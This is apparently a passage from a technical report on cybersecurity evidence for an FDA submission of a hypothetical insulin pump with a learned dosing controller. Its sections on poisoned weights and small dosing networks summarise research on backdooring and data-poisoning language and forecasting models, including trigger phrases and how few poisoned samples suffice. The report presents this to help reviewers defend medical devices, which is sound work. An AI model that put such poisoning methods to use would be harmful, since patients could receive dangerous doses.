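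A common hash method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. If the hash of the pump's file matches the one in the SBOM, the pump has the file that the manufacturer listed. But a network trained on poisoned data has a valid hash too, and nobody can tell from two different hashes whether the doses differ by a thousandth of a unit or by ten units. The hash is useful evidence of safety only when the manufacturer links it to test results for that exact file. Those results should also name the version of the runtime library, because a new version might round numbers differently and give a slightly different dose from the same weights.

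Even identifying a model is difficult if it adapts on the device. If each of the 40,000 pumps adjusted its weights once a day, there would be up to 14.6 million new hashes a year, and the manufacturer would have no approved value to compare them with. A changed hash could mean normal learning, a memory fault or an attack. CISA recommends a new SBOM for each software version, which would be impractical if every adjustment counted as a version. It recognises a similar problem with cloud software, which can change so often that new SBOMs might overwhelm both the producer and the customer. It suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots automatically, and a pump could likewise upload its current weights and their hash each night. These uploads would help an investigator reconstruct the events behind an overdose, but they would not show beforehand that the new weights were safe.

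A better design would keep the released weights in one file that never changes and store the wearer's adjustments in a second, much smaller file. The pump could still check the first file against the hash in the SBOM. For the second file, the manufacturer could list the program that makes the adjustments and the limits it must stay within. The manufacturer would have to test the pump's dosing across the full range those limits allow, because the dose depends on both files together and can't be determined from their hashes.

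## Modelling threats to the controller and testing it before submission

An SBOM lists the pump's software components, and the rest of the security file covers how someone could attack the pump and what would stop them. The FDA asks manufacturers for a threat model, a risk assessment, diagrams called architecture views, and security test reports. The maker of a learned controller can prepare most of this as it would for fixed firmware. The main difficulty is the glucose readings. A false reading can change the dose without anyone tampering with the pump's software, and neither encryption nor most software tests will detect it.

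### The threat model

A threat model identifies what an attacker could do to a system and sets out countermeasures. The FDA wants it to cover every part of the system and every stage from the supply chain and manufacturing to maintenance and disposal. Manufacturers can choose their method but should explain the choice and state their assumptions. For hospital devices, the FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The maker of the example pump would be wise to assume the same about the wearer's phone and home Wi-Fi.

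For a conventional pump, the threat model mainly covers the pump, its radio links, the app and the update server. A learned controller adds the weights, the training data and the computers used for training. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026), written at the research organisation MITRE for the US government, also covers the data used to test the trained model. An attacker who could alter both the training and the test data might get a poisoned network through its tests. Test data are easy to overlook because they never influence the weights.

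A threat model's assumptions largely determine which attacks it covers. *GlucOS* (2024) describes an automated insulin system whose users can load their own dosing models and connect any pump. Its threat model covers malicious dosing models and crafted inputs but excludes tampered sensors and pumps, because users choose their own hardware. That limit is reasonable for such a project, but the maker of the example pump could not adopt it, because the company decides which sensors its pump accepts.

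A manufacturer can also start from the harm and work backwards. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) uses a "systems-theoretic" method, which treats accidents as failures of control among interacting parts, not just failures of single components. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, picks a dangerous action, and looks for weaknesses in connected equipment that could lead to it.

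They applied the method to d-Nav, an authorised app that calculates insulin doses. They chose giving too much insulin as the dangerous action and used a language model to help work out the steps that could cause it. The resulting path started at a home router with an unpatched flaw, went through altered glucose readings and ended in an excessive dose. This analysis on paper doesn't show that the attack would succeed, but it does show why a threat model has to include equipment that the manufacturer neither makes nor controls.

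### Rating risks by exploitability

The usual method for assessing safety risks, set out in the standard ISO 14971, combines the severity of a harm with its probability. For example, a manufacturer can estimate how often a battery fails from returned pumps. The FDA argues that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, so it asks for a separate security assessment based on exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness.

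If a software fault in the example pump duplicated one reading in every 10 million, it would affect roughly one dose a day across the 40,000 pumps, which together make about 11.5 million decisions a day. A safety assessment might accept that. But an attacker who learned how to trigger the fault could duplicate a reading every five minutes in a chosen pump. The FDA likewise says that a rare software anomaly can become constant if someone causes it deliberately.

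The two assessments also cover different harms. Stealing a cryptographic key from one pump causes no immediate injury, but it may help someone attack other pumps later. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment. Manufacturers also have to check that a measure against one kind of risk does not create a risk of the other kind. For instance, if the example pump rejected every slightly unusual reading, false readings would do less harm, but the pump would often leave the wearer on the preset rate with high glucose.

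Before sale, a manufacturer can either assume the worst about exploitability or justify a lower rating. The FDA warns that a weakness a hired tester has exploited will probably become easier to exploit over the device's life. This matters especially for a learned controller because every pump running the same release has the same weights. Someone who extracted them from one pump could study the network indefinitely, and any attack they found might work on the other pumps. Keeping the weights secret makes this harder, but a low rating should not depend on secrecy alone.

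### The four architecture views

The FDA recommends at least four kinds of architecture view, each with diagrams and an explanation:

- **Global system view.** This shows the device and all its connections. For the example pump, it should include the training computers and the contractor that labels the data, as well as the sensor, phone and server.
- **Multi-patient harm view.** This explains how the system would resist or respond to an attack on many patients at once. The FDA gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch the patients. In the pump's case, one bad weights file could reach 40,000 people.
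- **Updatability and patchability view.** This follows an update all the way to the device, including any equipment on the route that the manufacturer doesn't control. New weights for the pump pass through the wearer's phone.
- **Security use case views.** These cover each function through which an attack could affect safety, in states such as start-up, standby and delivering treatment.

FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) also calls for a use case view that covers the AI. The most useful view for the example pump would follow a single glucose reading from the sensor, through the network, to the dose.

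### AI risks in the FDA's draft

The draft names seven AI risks that cyber threats can affect. It lists them together, but only some are attacks in themselves.

| Risk | Meaning | Attack or fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone puts false or altered data into what the model learns from | Attack |
| Model inversion or stealing | Someone uses forged or altered data to infer details of a model or copy it | Attack |
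| Model evasion | Someone crafts inputs that make a finished model give a wrong output | Attack |
| Data leakage | Sensitive training data, or data the model is processing, reach someone who should not have them | Result of an attack or of careless handling |
| Overfitting | The model fits its training examples too closely and copes badly with new data | Fault that an attack can cause or worsen |
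| Model bias | The model makes systematic errors, for instance for one group of patients | Fault that an attack can cause or worsen |
| Performance drift | The model becomes less accurate as the data it receives change | Fault that an attack can cause or worsen |

Drift is the clearest example of a fault that can occur without an attacker. In a separate section on monitoring, the FDA attributes drift to changes in patients, disease patterns or input data, and says people may be slow to notice it in a highly automated device. The example pump could drift if a sensor supplier slightly altered its product. An attacker could produce the same symptoms by gradually shifting the sensor readings. The manufacturer needs to find out which has happened, because retraining on recent data may correct ordinary drift but could also train the next release on an attacker's false readings.

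The FDA suggests controls for several of these risks. It proposes authenticating and cleaning the data and looking for anomalies to counter poisoning. For evasion, it proposes strict input checks and adversarial training, in which the manufacturer trains the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to handle them. The agency warns that adversarial training can make a model less accurate and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off. In an insulin pump, a network trained to discount sudden rises in glucose might give too little insulin after a real meal. Some of the other suggestions are less relevant to dosing, such as a hidden watermark, which can prove who owns a model but doesn't protect the wearer.

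### CR515 and the questions reviewers ask

Manufacturers can find a longer list of threats in *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515:2025), a 26-page document from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US organisation that develops device standards. CR515 covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or affect it differently, according to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, and supplements SW96, AAMI's standard for managing device security risks.

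CR515 sets out 15 types of threat across the life of a model, according to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. They include poisoning, evasion and model inversion, which are also in the FDA's draft, and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Two others are less prominent in the FDA's list of seven. In an output integrity attack, someone changes the model's result, such as the example pump's dose after the network has calculated it. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with a machine-learning library or another outside component.

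CR515 is a consensus report, which requires less stringent review and approval than a full standard. AAMI (2026) explains that its committee chose this format because threats were developing quickly. The FDA added the report to its list of recognised standards, effective 19 February 2026. Manufacturers can therefore declare conformity to CR515, but they don't have to use it.

Companies may find the report hard to ignore even though it is optional. Alyx Arnett, who edits a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff, quotes the quality consultant Eric Henry, who says he has seen the FDA copy text from optional standards into its deficiency letters. Henry also criticises CR515 for not making clear how its advice fits into companies' existing software design controls. He recommends basing the work on IEC 81001-5-1 and adding points from CR515 where they apply. That would suit the example pump,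 since most of its software is conventional.

Hogan Lovells reported in 2026 a "dramatic increase" in cybersecurity questions from the FDA specific to AI devices, on subjects such as data control, poisoning and access to personal data. Some clients were surprised to receive detailed questions about products with only a USB port. This is one firm's experience, reported without figures, and the firm sells advice on such submissions. Still, it suggests that manufacturers should prepare answers before the FDA finalises its draft.

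### Authentic readings that are wrong

Authentication establishes a reading's integrity but, as the FDA acknowledges, not its validity, so a properly signed reading can still be wrong.

Suppose a wearer's glucose is 90 mg/dL but the sensor reports 160, either because it is failing or because someone has interfered with it before it signs the reading. The example pump would process the reading as follows:

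1. The pump checks the signature and confirms that the reading came from the paired sensor unaltered.
2. It checks that the number is within the sensor's range. A reading of 160 is quite ordinary, so it passes.
3. The network responds to the apparent high with more insulin. If the wearer's target is 110 mg/dL and one unit lowers glucose by 50, a standard correction would be one unit. Assume the network gives about the same, spread over the next half hour.
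4. The dose limiter lets each dose through because it is below the cap.
5. The insulin takes effect over the next few hours, and glucose falls from 90 towards 40 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause confusion or unconsciousness.

By the time the sensor gives a correct reading again, the pump may already have delivered the extra insulin.

A conventional controller would make much the same mistake, but an engineer can use its equations to calculate how much extra insulin a given error will cause. A neural network's output may change little with one pattern of errors and a lot with another that looks almost the same. Chase and colleagues note that developers have no good way to follow a model's reasoning step by step and learn why it made a particular decision. They also warn that AI systems may give different outputs for identical inputs. This doesn't apply to the example pump because its network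 is locked, so a tester can reproduce a bad dose once someone has found it.

Better training can't fully solve the problem. If a false series of readings exactly matches the one a real meal would produce, the network has to give the same dose in both cases. To tell them apart, the pump needs separate information, such as a finger-prick test, a second sensor or the wearer's own report of a meal. Fully automated systems aim to eliminate meal reports, which would remove one of these checks.

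An attacker also does not always need false data. *GlucOS* includes the possibility of someone serving the wearer carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate so that genuine readings lead the model to a bad dose. This would be impractical against many people, but it means that even a perfect sensor would not rule out evasion.

### Experiments on glucose and dosing models

Researchers have studied manipulated inputs using recorded data, computer models and laboratory equipment. No patient received a manipulated dose in any of the experiments described here.

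*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) tested two versions of a neural network that forecasts glucose, one trained on a single patient's data and the other on all the patients' data. The simulated attacker replaced low or normal readings with values above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or above 180 mg/dL after a meal, so that the network would forecast high glucose. The researchers compared forecasting errors with and without the manipulation. This comparison measures how far the forecast moved, which only indirectly indicates how much extra insulin a patient would receive.

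*Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) used a similar attack to study defences, with records from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. It used a published forecasting model because commercial algorithms are often confidential. The simulated system also had an anomaly detector, a program that looks for manipulated readings before they affect the dose. Twelve people are too few to show how often such a detector would raise false alarms among 40,000 wearers. In the simulated system, the phone app calculates a dose and the patient approves it before the pump delivers it. The example pump has no approval step, so a wrong forecast would be more dangerous.

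Both experiments assume that the attacker can already change the readings. They also replace normal values with high ones, which would probably make a conventional controller give too much insulin as well. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of the danger of false readings than of a weakness specific to neural networks.

*ReLUSyn* (2021) is closer to the example pump because it tested an attack on a network that sets the dose itself. The network took in 37 pairs of glucose and insulin values, covering about three hours. It had two layers of 50 units each and about 6,350 adjustable numbers, which makes it roughly as small as the networks now in trials. The simulated attacker looked for changes to the inputs that would make the controller repeatedly choose a dose just under the permitted maximum. If the maximum were 0.2 units every five minutes, these doses would total nearly 2.4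 units in an hour. A tester should therefore check the total over several hours as well as each dose. The study is five years old and used a model of an artificial pancreas, not a product.

### Recalls and weaknesses in machine-learning devices

In earlier work, Mitra and colleagues had also examined 15 devices already on sale that use machine learning. They judged 11 of them susceptible to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds false inputs to a finished model. They based this judgement on known weaknesses in connected equipment and published attacks on similar models, and for several devices they had to guess which type of model the manufacturer used. The figure therefore shows plausible routes of attack, not actual break-ins.

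Their search of FDA records found more than 1,460 adverse events involving machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8%, or roughly 114, were injuries. Around 60.7% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed detections. The reports cover device problems of all kinds, and the model may not have caused them, but they suggest that bad input data are a common problem even without an attacker.

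For example, some versions of the Dario glucose monitoring app could record the same reading twice, which led to a recall of 126,271 units. A person looking at a logbook might notice the duplicate. A network designed to receive a new reading every five minutes could respond as if glucose had stopped changing, so testers should include duplicated and missing readings as well as wrong ones.

Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries of authorised machine-learning devices. For more than 65% of the devices, the summary either gave no information on how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, but mentions have become more common in recent years. A summary omits much of what the company sends the FDA, so some manufacturers may have assessed security without publishing the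 assessment.

### Testing the controller

The FDA's general guidance recommends testing whether each security measure works, searching for known and unknown weaknesses, and penetration testing. Its draft guidance on AI specifically recommends penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which a program sends large numbers of malformed inputs. A learned controller also needs to be tested for how false but well-formed readings affect the dose.

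| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop simulation | The controller kept virtual patients safe in the situations tested | Real patients who respond differently, and situations nobody simulated |
| Stress test with bounded input errors | Errors up to a chosen size did not change the dose by more than a set amount | Larger errors, and any combinations the tester did not cover |
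| Fuzz testing | Malformed messages did not crash the pump or cause an unsafe dose | Well-formed messages that contain false readings |
| Penetration testing | The testers did not break in within the time and scope they had | More skilled or patient attackers, and anything outside the scope |

In a closed-loop simulation, a computer model of a patient produces glucose values, the controller chooses a dose, and the model calculates how that dose changes the next value. The simulation therefore captures how one wrong dose affects later readings. To test security, the tester gives the controller false readings while tracking the virtual patient's true glucose.

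*Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* tested an attack on real equipment. A commercial sensor measured glucose in a test rig that followed a virtual patient's glucose level. In three normal runs, the sensor's readings differed from the intended values by an average of 3.6%. The researchers then used a phone app to replace the sensor's data with false values, and compared the virtual patient's glucose and active insulin with their levels in normal operation. A rig like this can reveal faults in the sensor, radio link and app that a purely software simulation would miss, but three runs with one virtual patient can't show how a population of wearers would fare.

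If the example pump completes 10,000 simulated days without causing a severe low, the true rate could still statistically be as high as about three in 10,000 days, or up to 12 severe lows a day among 40,000 wearers. That estimate holds only if the simulated days resemble ordinary use. It does not show how often an attack would succeed, because an attacker would deliberately choose unusual conditions.

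A stress test with bounded errors looks for the worst case within a limit. If *f* is the network, *x* the recent readings and *d* a set of errors, the tester looks for the largest value of:

extra dose = f(x + d) − f(x), where each error in d is between −b and +b

The manufacturer can first set *b* to the sensor's normal error and then repeat the test with larger values. Suppose *b* is 15 mg/dL and the largest extra dose is 0.05 units. If this happened at every dose for an hour, the wearer would receive 0.6 extra units, which would eventually lower glucose by about 30 mg/dL with the correction factor used earlier. Because small extra doses can add up, the tester should also run the worst cases through the closed-loop simulation.

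There are too many combinations to try them all. Three hours of readings gives the network 36 values, and if each could be either 15 mg/dL too high or too low, there would be about 69 billion combinations for a single starting history. Random sampling could easily miss the worst one. A search that uses the network's weights to look for large changes in dose is a much tougher test, and the manufacturer can run it because it has the weights. For a network this small, software may be able to prove a limit that holds for all errors up to *b*. That proof would be stronger evidence than any number of samples, but it would cover only the histories and error sizes that the manufacturer specified.

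Ordinary code analysis reveals little about the weights, but it can find flaws in the Bluetooth library or in the program that runs the neural network. Chase and colleagues stress that AI systems have the same coding errors as other software. They also recommend having experts look for odd behaviour by hand, since automated tests tend to find the more obvious problems.

The FDA wants penetration test reports to state who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they tested, for how long and by which methods. A reviewer of the example pump should look closely at the scope, because testers who spent two weeks on the Bluetooth link may have learned nothing about whether an outsider could reach the training computers or upload false readings through an ordinary account. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals after release, such as yearly.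 With a new network every quarter, an annual test would cover only one release in four.

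## Checking which guarantees of fixed firmware survive a model update

Every test result for the example pump comes from one set of weights, and the maker plans to replace those weights four times a year. With fixed firmware, much of the old evidence would still apply after an update. A reviewer has to work out how much still applies when a learned controller is updated, and what evidence could replace the rest.

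### Five guarantees of fixed firmware

Fixed firmware lets a reviewer rely on five things:

- The version that the manufacturer tested is the one running in the patient's device.
- A digital signature shows who released it. The manufacturer computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and the device rejects any file whose signature does not match.
- An engineer can trace a change in behaviour to particular lines of code.
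- Old tests still count for the parts that an update did not touch.
- All devices on one version behave alike, so a fault in one pump exists in all of them.

These guarantees have exceptions even for ordinary software. In 2024, a new version of Tandem's phone app drained the pump's battery, although the dosing code had not changed. The table shows how well each guarantee holds when a learned controller sets the dose.

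| Guarantee | Locked model | Retrained model | On-device adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested version is the one running | Holds | Holds if the maker tests every release | Fails at the first adjustment |
| Signature shows who released it | Holds, but says nothing about the training data | Holds, with the same gap at every release | Holds for the released file only |
| Change traceable to lines of code | Holds for the code, not for the weights | Fails for dosing, since every weight may change | Fails for dosing, and the history is lost unless the pump logs it |
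| Old tests count for unchanged parts | Holds | Holds for the surrounding code, fails for dosing | Holds for the surrounding code, fails for dosing |
| All devices on one version behave alike | Holds | Holds within each release | Fails |

A locked model keeps most of the guarantees of fixed firmware. But if it gives a bad dose, the maker has to retrain the network or add a rule outside it, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

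The FDA recommends that devices verify the signature on the version number as well as on the software, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an older release with a known weakness. But the pump's maker may want to go back to older weights if a retrained network turns out worse. For such exceptional cases, the FDA suggests signing new metadata that authorises the downgrade.

### Regressions after retraining

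Retraining can change every dose, because training adjusts the weights together and most weights influence the dose in most situations. Retraining that improves doses after dinner can also alter the dose at 3 a.m.

Researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong after an update a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the rate as:

negative flip rate = cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

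Average accuracy can hide these flips because cases that go from wrong to right cancel them out. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven image classifiers by treating one as the replacement for another. In one pairing, the error rate fell only from 12.97% to 12.89%, yet 4.09% of the images went from right to wrong. These classifiers differed in design as well as weights, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) also reports a high rate of right-to-wrong flips when developers simply retrain the same starting model on old and new data together.

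The problem is no smaller in large models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates to language models, all of which raised average accuracy. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. The study also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify these failures as they happened, but found none that worked across all tasks and updates.

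A dose is not simply right or wrong, so the pump's maker would need its own definition of a flip. It could count a flip whenever the old release kept a simulated patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and the new one does not. The FDA advises manufacturers to preserve their regression tests, and a fixed set of simulated patients would serve as those tests for the network.

An update can help a clinical model identify more patients overall while missing more in one group. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used 78,475 emergency visits to test a model that predicts which patients will need admission. The update added laboratory results, which only some patients had three hours after arrival. Each model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, the updated model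 flagged 4.2%, whereas a model retrained on the old inputs flagged 18.8%. The update caught more admitted patients overall, so an average would have shown only the improvement. At a second hospital, the two models flagged 4.9% and 22.6% of admitted patients without laboratory results.

Part of this effect comes from competition for places on a list, which has no equivalent in an insulin pump, but the rest could carry over. If a new release of the pump's network also uses heart rate from a smartwatch, training may make recent glucose readings count for less and heart rate for more. The same altered weights would also set doses for wearers who have no watch. In the hospital study, separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results recovered most or all of the loss. The pump's maker could test wearers without a watch separately and keep the old network for them if they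 did worse with the new one.

Forgetting is another source of regressions. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, explain that a model trained further on new cases alone can lose what it learned from earlier ones. The example pump is at risk because the company trains each release only on the latest quarter of wearers' data. Data from January to March include nothing from summer, when heat can speed up insulin absorption. Mixing in a sample of older data helps, but privacy rules may require the company to delete some of it. González and colleagues add that manufacturers need to decide in advance what to do when an update helps some patients and harms others. Few manufacturers have faced that decision so far. The paper cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data.

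### Updates that only look better

The maker might install a new network whenever it scores higher than the old one on validation data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested that rule on five collections of prediction tasks. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates the rule accepted were no better than the old model on data held out from the start. This happens because developers often try many candidates, pick the one with the highest score, and then use that same score as evidence of improvement, even though it is partly luck.

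When the validation score rose by half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when it rose by more than two points. Sunaryono's stricter rule tests each candidate on data not used to choose it, and accepts it only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. On 12 clinical tasks, this reduced false improvements from 20% of accepted updates to none. The tasks used past records and none involved dosing, but the statistical problem is the same. Quarterly retraining will often produce small gains, so the maker should be prepared to release nothing in some quarters.

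Small losses can also build up, an effect that Sunaryono calls bio-creep. If tests of the pump could not detect a drop of half a percentage point in time in range, eight releases over two years could together reduce it by four points. The maker should therefore compare each release with the original as well as with the previous one.

### Poisoned weights with a valid signature

A signature protects the weights only after the manufacturer signs them. If someone tampers with the training data beforehand, the manufacturer signs the poisoned network and every pump accepts it. A corrupt employee could also add malicious code to conventional firmware before it is signed, but a reviewer could find it by reading the code.

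Altered weights can be hard to notice. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a language model's weights and made it repeat false medical facts, while it performed as well as before on other medical tasks. A signature check would catch that change only if it were made after the company signed the file.

Attackers can do something similar by using the training data to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase,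 even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a medical AI model, typically with success rates of at least 60%. They emphasise that hospital staff who contribute data in their ordinary work could insert that many. The success rates were measured in laboratory experiments, but the review's eight attack scenarios are hypothetical and its detection delays of 6 to 12 months are estimates. Some attacks on medical AI have little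 bearing on an insulin pump. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, describes tampering with a library that a model consults when it answers, and a dosing network has no such library.

Research on forecasting is more relevant to the pump. *TimeGuard* (2026) notes that earlier work on poisoning with time-series data mostly dealt with classifiers, including ones for physiological signals. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that forecast traffic, weather and electricity use. A poisoned network gave the attacker's chosen forecast after a trigger but stayed about as accurate as before on other inputs, so ordinary validation might not reveal the attack.

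They also propose a defence. To teach the network a false response, an attacker must repeatedly place similar false outcomes after the trigger, so the defence searches for outcomes that recur more often than the time of day would explain. It replaces the suspicious values with estimates from other sensors before training begins. Against one attack, this cut the trigger's average effect on the attacker's success rate from 64 percentage points to about 1.

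The search for recurring outcomes might work on glucose data, although irregular meals would make it harder. Repairing suspicious data would not work, because the method relies on sensors whose readings change together, as those on neighbouring roads do. One wearer's glucose is almost no help in estimating another's, so the pump's maker would have to discard the suspicious data.

### Poisoning a small dosing network

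No published experiment appears to have poisoned the training data of an insulin-dosing network, so the results above carry over only in part. The networks now in trials have a few thousand weights, not billions. A network that small has less room to store a rare exception without changing its ordinary doses, so an attacker might need more poisoned data and the maker might be more likely to notice the attack.

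Getting tampered readings into the training data would be easy, however. Obioma and colleagues show that a tampered stretch of *k* readings affects L + H + k − 1 training examples, where L is the number of readings in each example's history and H the number in its forecast. If each of the pump's examples pairs three hours of readings with the following hour, one tampered hour affects 36 + 12 + 12 − 1 = 59 examples, and a tampered day affects 335. A single ordinary account could supply that many. They would be a tiny share of the data from 40,000 pumps, which produce about a billion readings in a quarter, but the language-model results suggest that the number of tampered examples may matter more than their share.

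False accounts can do more harm by imitating a rare pattern than a common one. One false account among 40,000 would hardly change the average dose after breakfast. But if only 20 genuine wearers ever show a certain pattern, such as the glucose response to a rare drug, five false accounts could supply a fifth of the data on it. The network could then give those 20 people wrong doses even without a trigger. Capping each account's contribution would not fully solve this, so the maker should also check by hand any pattern that comes from only a few accounts.

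### Loss of robustness against crafted inputs

Retraining a network can make it more vulnerable to the crafted readings described in the previous section, even as its ordinary performance improves. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked image models during further training on a new task. On one dataset, the share of attacked images that the models still classified correctly rose to about 25%, then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on ordinary images climbed to about 90%. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have kept training well past the point where the models best resisted attack.

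Angioni and colleagues found that updates made models less robust on some images even when the new model was more robust on average. In those updates, attacks on roughly 2% to 6% of all test images failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. Training only to prevent negative flips, where the new model misclassifies an unattacked image that the old one got right, often reduced robustness. In one case it cut negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12% of images but raised the share of attacked images that the model got wrong from about 41% to 84%. A method that also penalised lost robustness kept that share at about 40% and still reduced negative flips, though by less.

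Shrinking a network to fit on a pump may add to the problem. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that when researchers removed parts of an image model and then trained it further, its adversarial robustness fell much faster than its accuracy.

All these experiments used images, which have thousands of input values for an attacker to adjust. The pump's network takes only 36 recent readings and perhaps as many doses, so the losses could be smaller. The maker should still repeat the search for worst-case inputs on every release, rather than just replay the attacks that worked on the last network, because the new one may have different weaknesses.

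### Learning from the controller's own doses

After the first release, the pump's training data come from wearers whose insulin the network was controlling. Suppose that whenever glucose is 200 mg/dL, the current network gives 1.8 extra units and glucose falls to 110. The logs then contain thousands of such falls and almost no record of what happens at 200 without the extra insulin. A network that learned to forecast from the readings alone could predict the same fall even when no extra insulin is given. If the maker used that forecast to set doses, wearers would get too little insulin.

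Including past doses among the inputs, as *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does, is only a partial remedy. A locked network always gives the same dose for the same inputs, so the logs rarely show two different doses in the same situation. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the insulin from the effects of the conditions that led to the dose when training on those logs. Manual doses and periods on the preset rate add some variation, but unrecorded pen injections, described earlier, make the data more misleading.

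Data from other controllers would help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022) explores learning from existing records, including those of badly adjusted PID controllers, to avoid experimenting on patients. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) generates its training examples with a PID controller and simulated patients, using a simulator the FDA accepts in place of animal tests. But the supply of real data from older controllers will shrink as wearers move to the new pump.

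Through this loop, the effects of poisoning can also outlast the poisoned release. Suppose tampered data caused release 2027.1 to give too little insulin after dinner. The maker discovers this, deletes the data and trains the next network from the clean parent model. If the new training set includes logs from pumps that ran 2027.1, it still contains records of thousands of underdosed dinners. The maker should therefore label all log data with the release that was controlling the doses at the time. On-device adaptation makes the loop much faster, because the network can learn from its own doses within hours and nobody reviews the data in between.

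### The number of test days each release needs

Suppose the maker wants to show that a dangerous dosing failure happens on fewer than 1 in 10,000 patient-days. If the true rate is *p* and the days are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* days is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

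For a *p* of 1 in 10,000, *n* is about 30,000 patient-days with no failures. If one failure occurs, the maker needs about 47,000 patient-days in total to support the same claim.

Most studies collect far fewer than 30,000 patient-days. The research dataset used in *GUIDE* (2026) contains about 26,700 hours of data from 25 adults on automated pumps, or roughly 1,100 patient-days. To reach 30,000, about 333 people would have to wear the new release for 90 days, and the next release would be due by then. The total would also overstate the evidence, because 90 days from one person are not independent. Even a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 patient-days would mean four failures a day among 40,000 wearers.

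With fixed firmware, the manufacturer runs such a test once and relies on it for years. If no evidence carried over between releases, four releases a year would need 120,000 patient-days of testing a year. For on-device adaptation, the calculation has no clear meaning, because the network on day 90 is not the one the wearer started with.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the model is safe from a deliberate attack. A backdoor could respond to one exact sequence of 12 changes in glucose, where each change can take any of ten values. There are a trillion such sequences, and the 8.64 million dosing decisions in the 30,000 test days could cover at most about 0.001% of them. The test would almost certainly miss the trigger, but an attacker who knows the sequence could produce it at any time.

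### Dose limiters

A dose limiter restores some assurance because it does not depend on how the network computed its output. It is a short piece of fixed code, so all five guarantees hold for it and its tests remain valid when the network's weights change.

The simplest limiter caps each dose or the delivery rate. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023), for example, limits a learned controller to between 0 and 10 units an hour and stops all insulin when there is a risk of low glucose. A cap that high allows enough insulin for meals but offers little protection by itself. If one unit lowers a wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL, ten units would lower it by 500 mg/dL.

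A better limiter counts the insulin that is still working from earlier doses, known as insulin on board. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* approximates it with exponential decay, as does Loop, an insulin controller in real-world use:

insulin on board = d₁ · e^(−t₁/τ) + d₂ · e^(−t₂/τ) + …

Each *d* is a past dose, each *t* is the time since that dose, and τ sets how quickly insulin wears off. For the example pump, take τ as 120 minutes and count only insulin above the wearer's normal background rate. The limiter then applies this rule, where G is the current reading:

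largest extra dose = (G − 80)/50 − insulin on board

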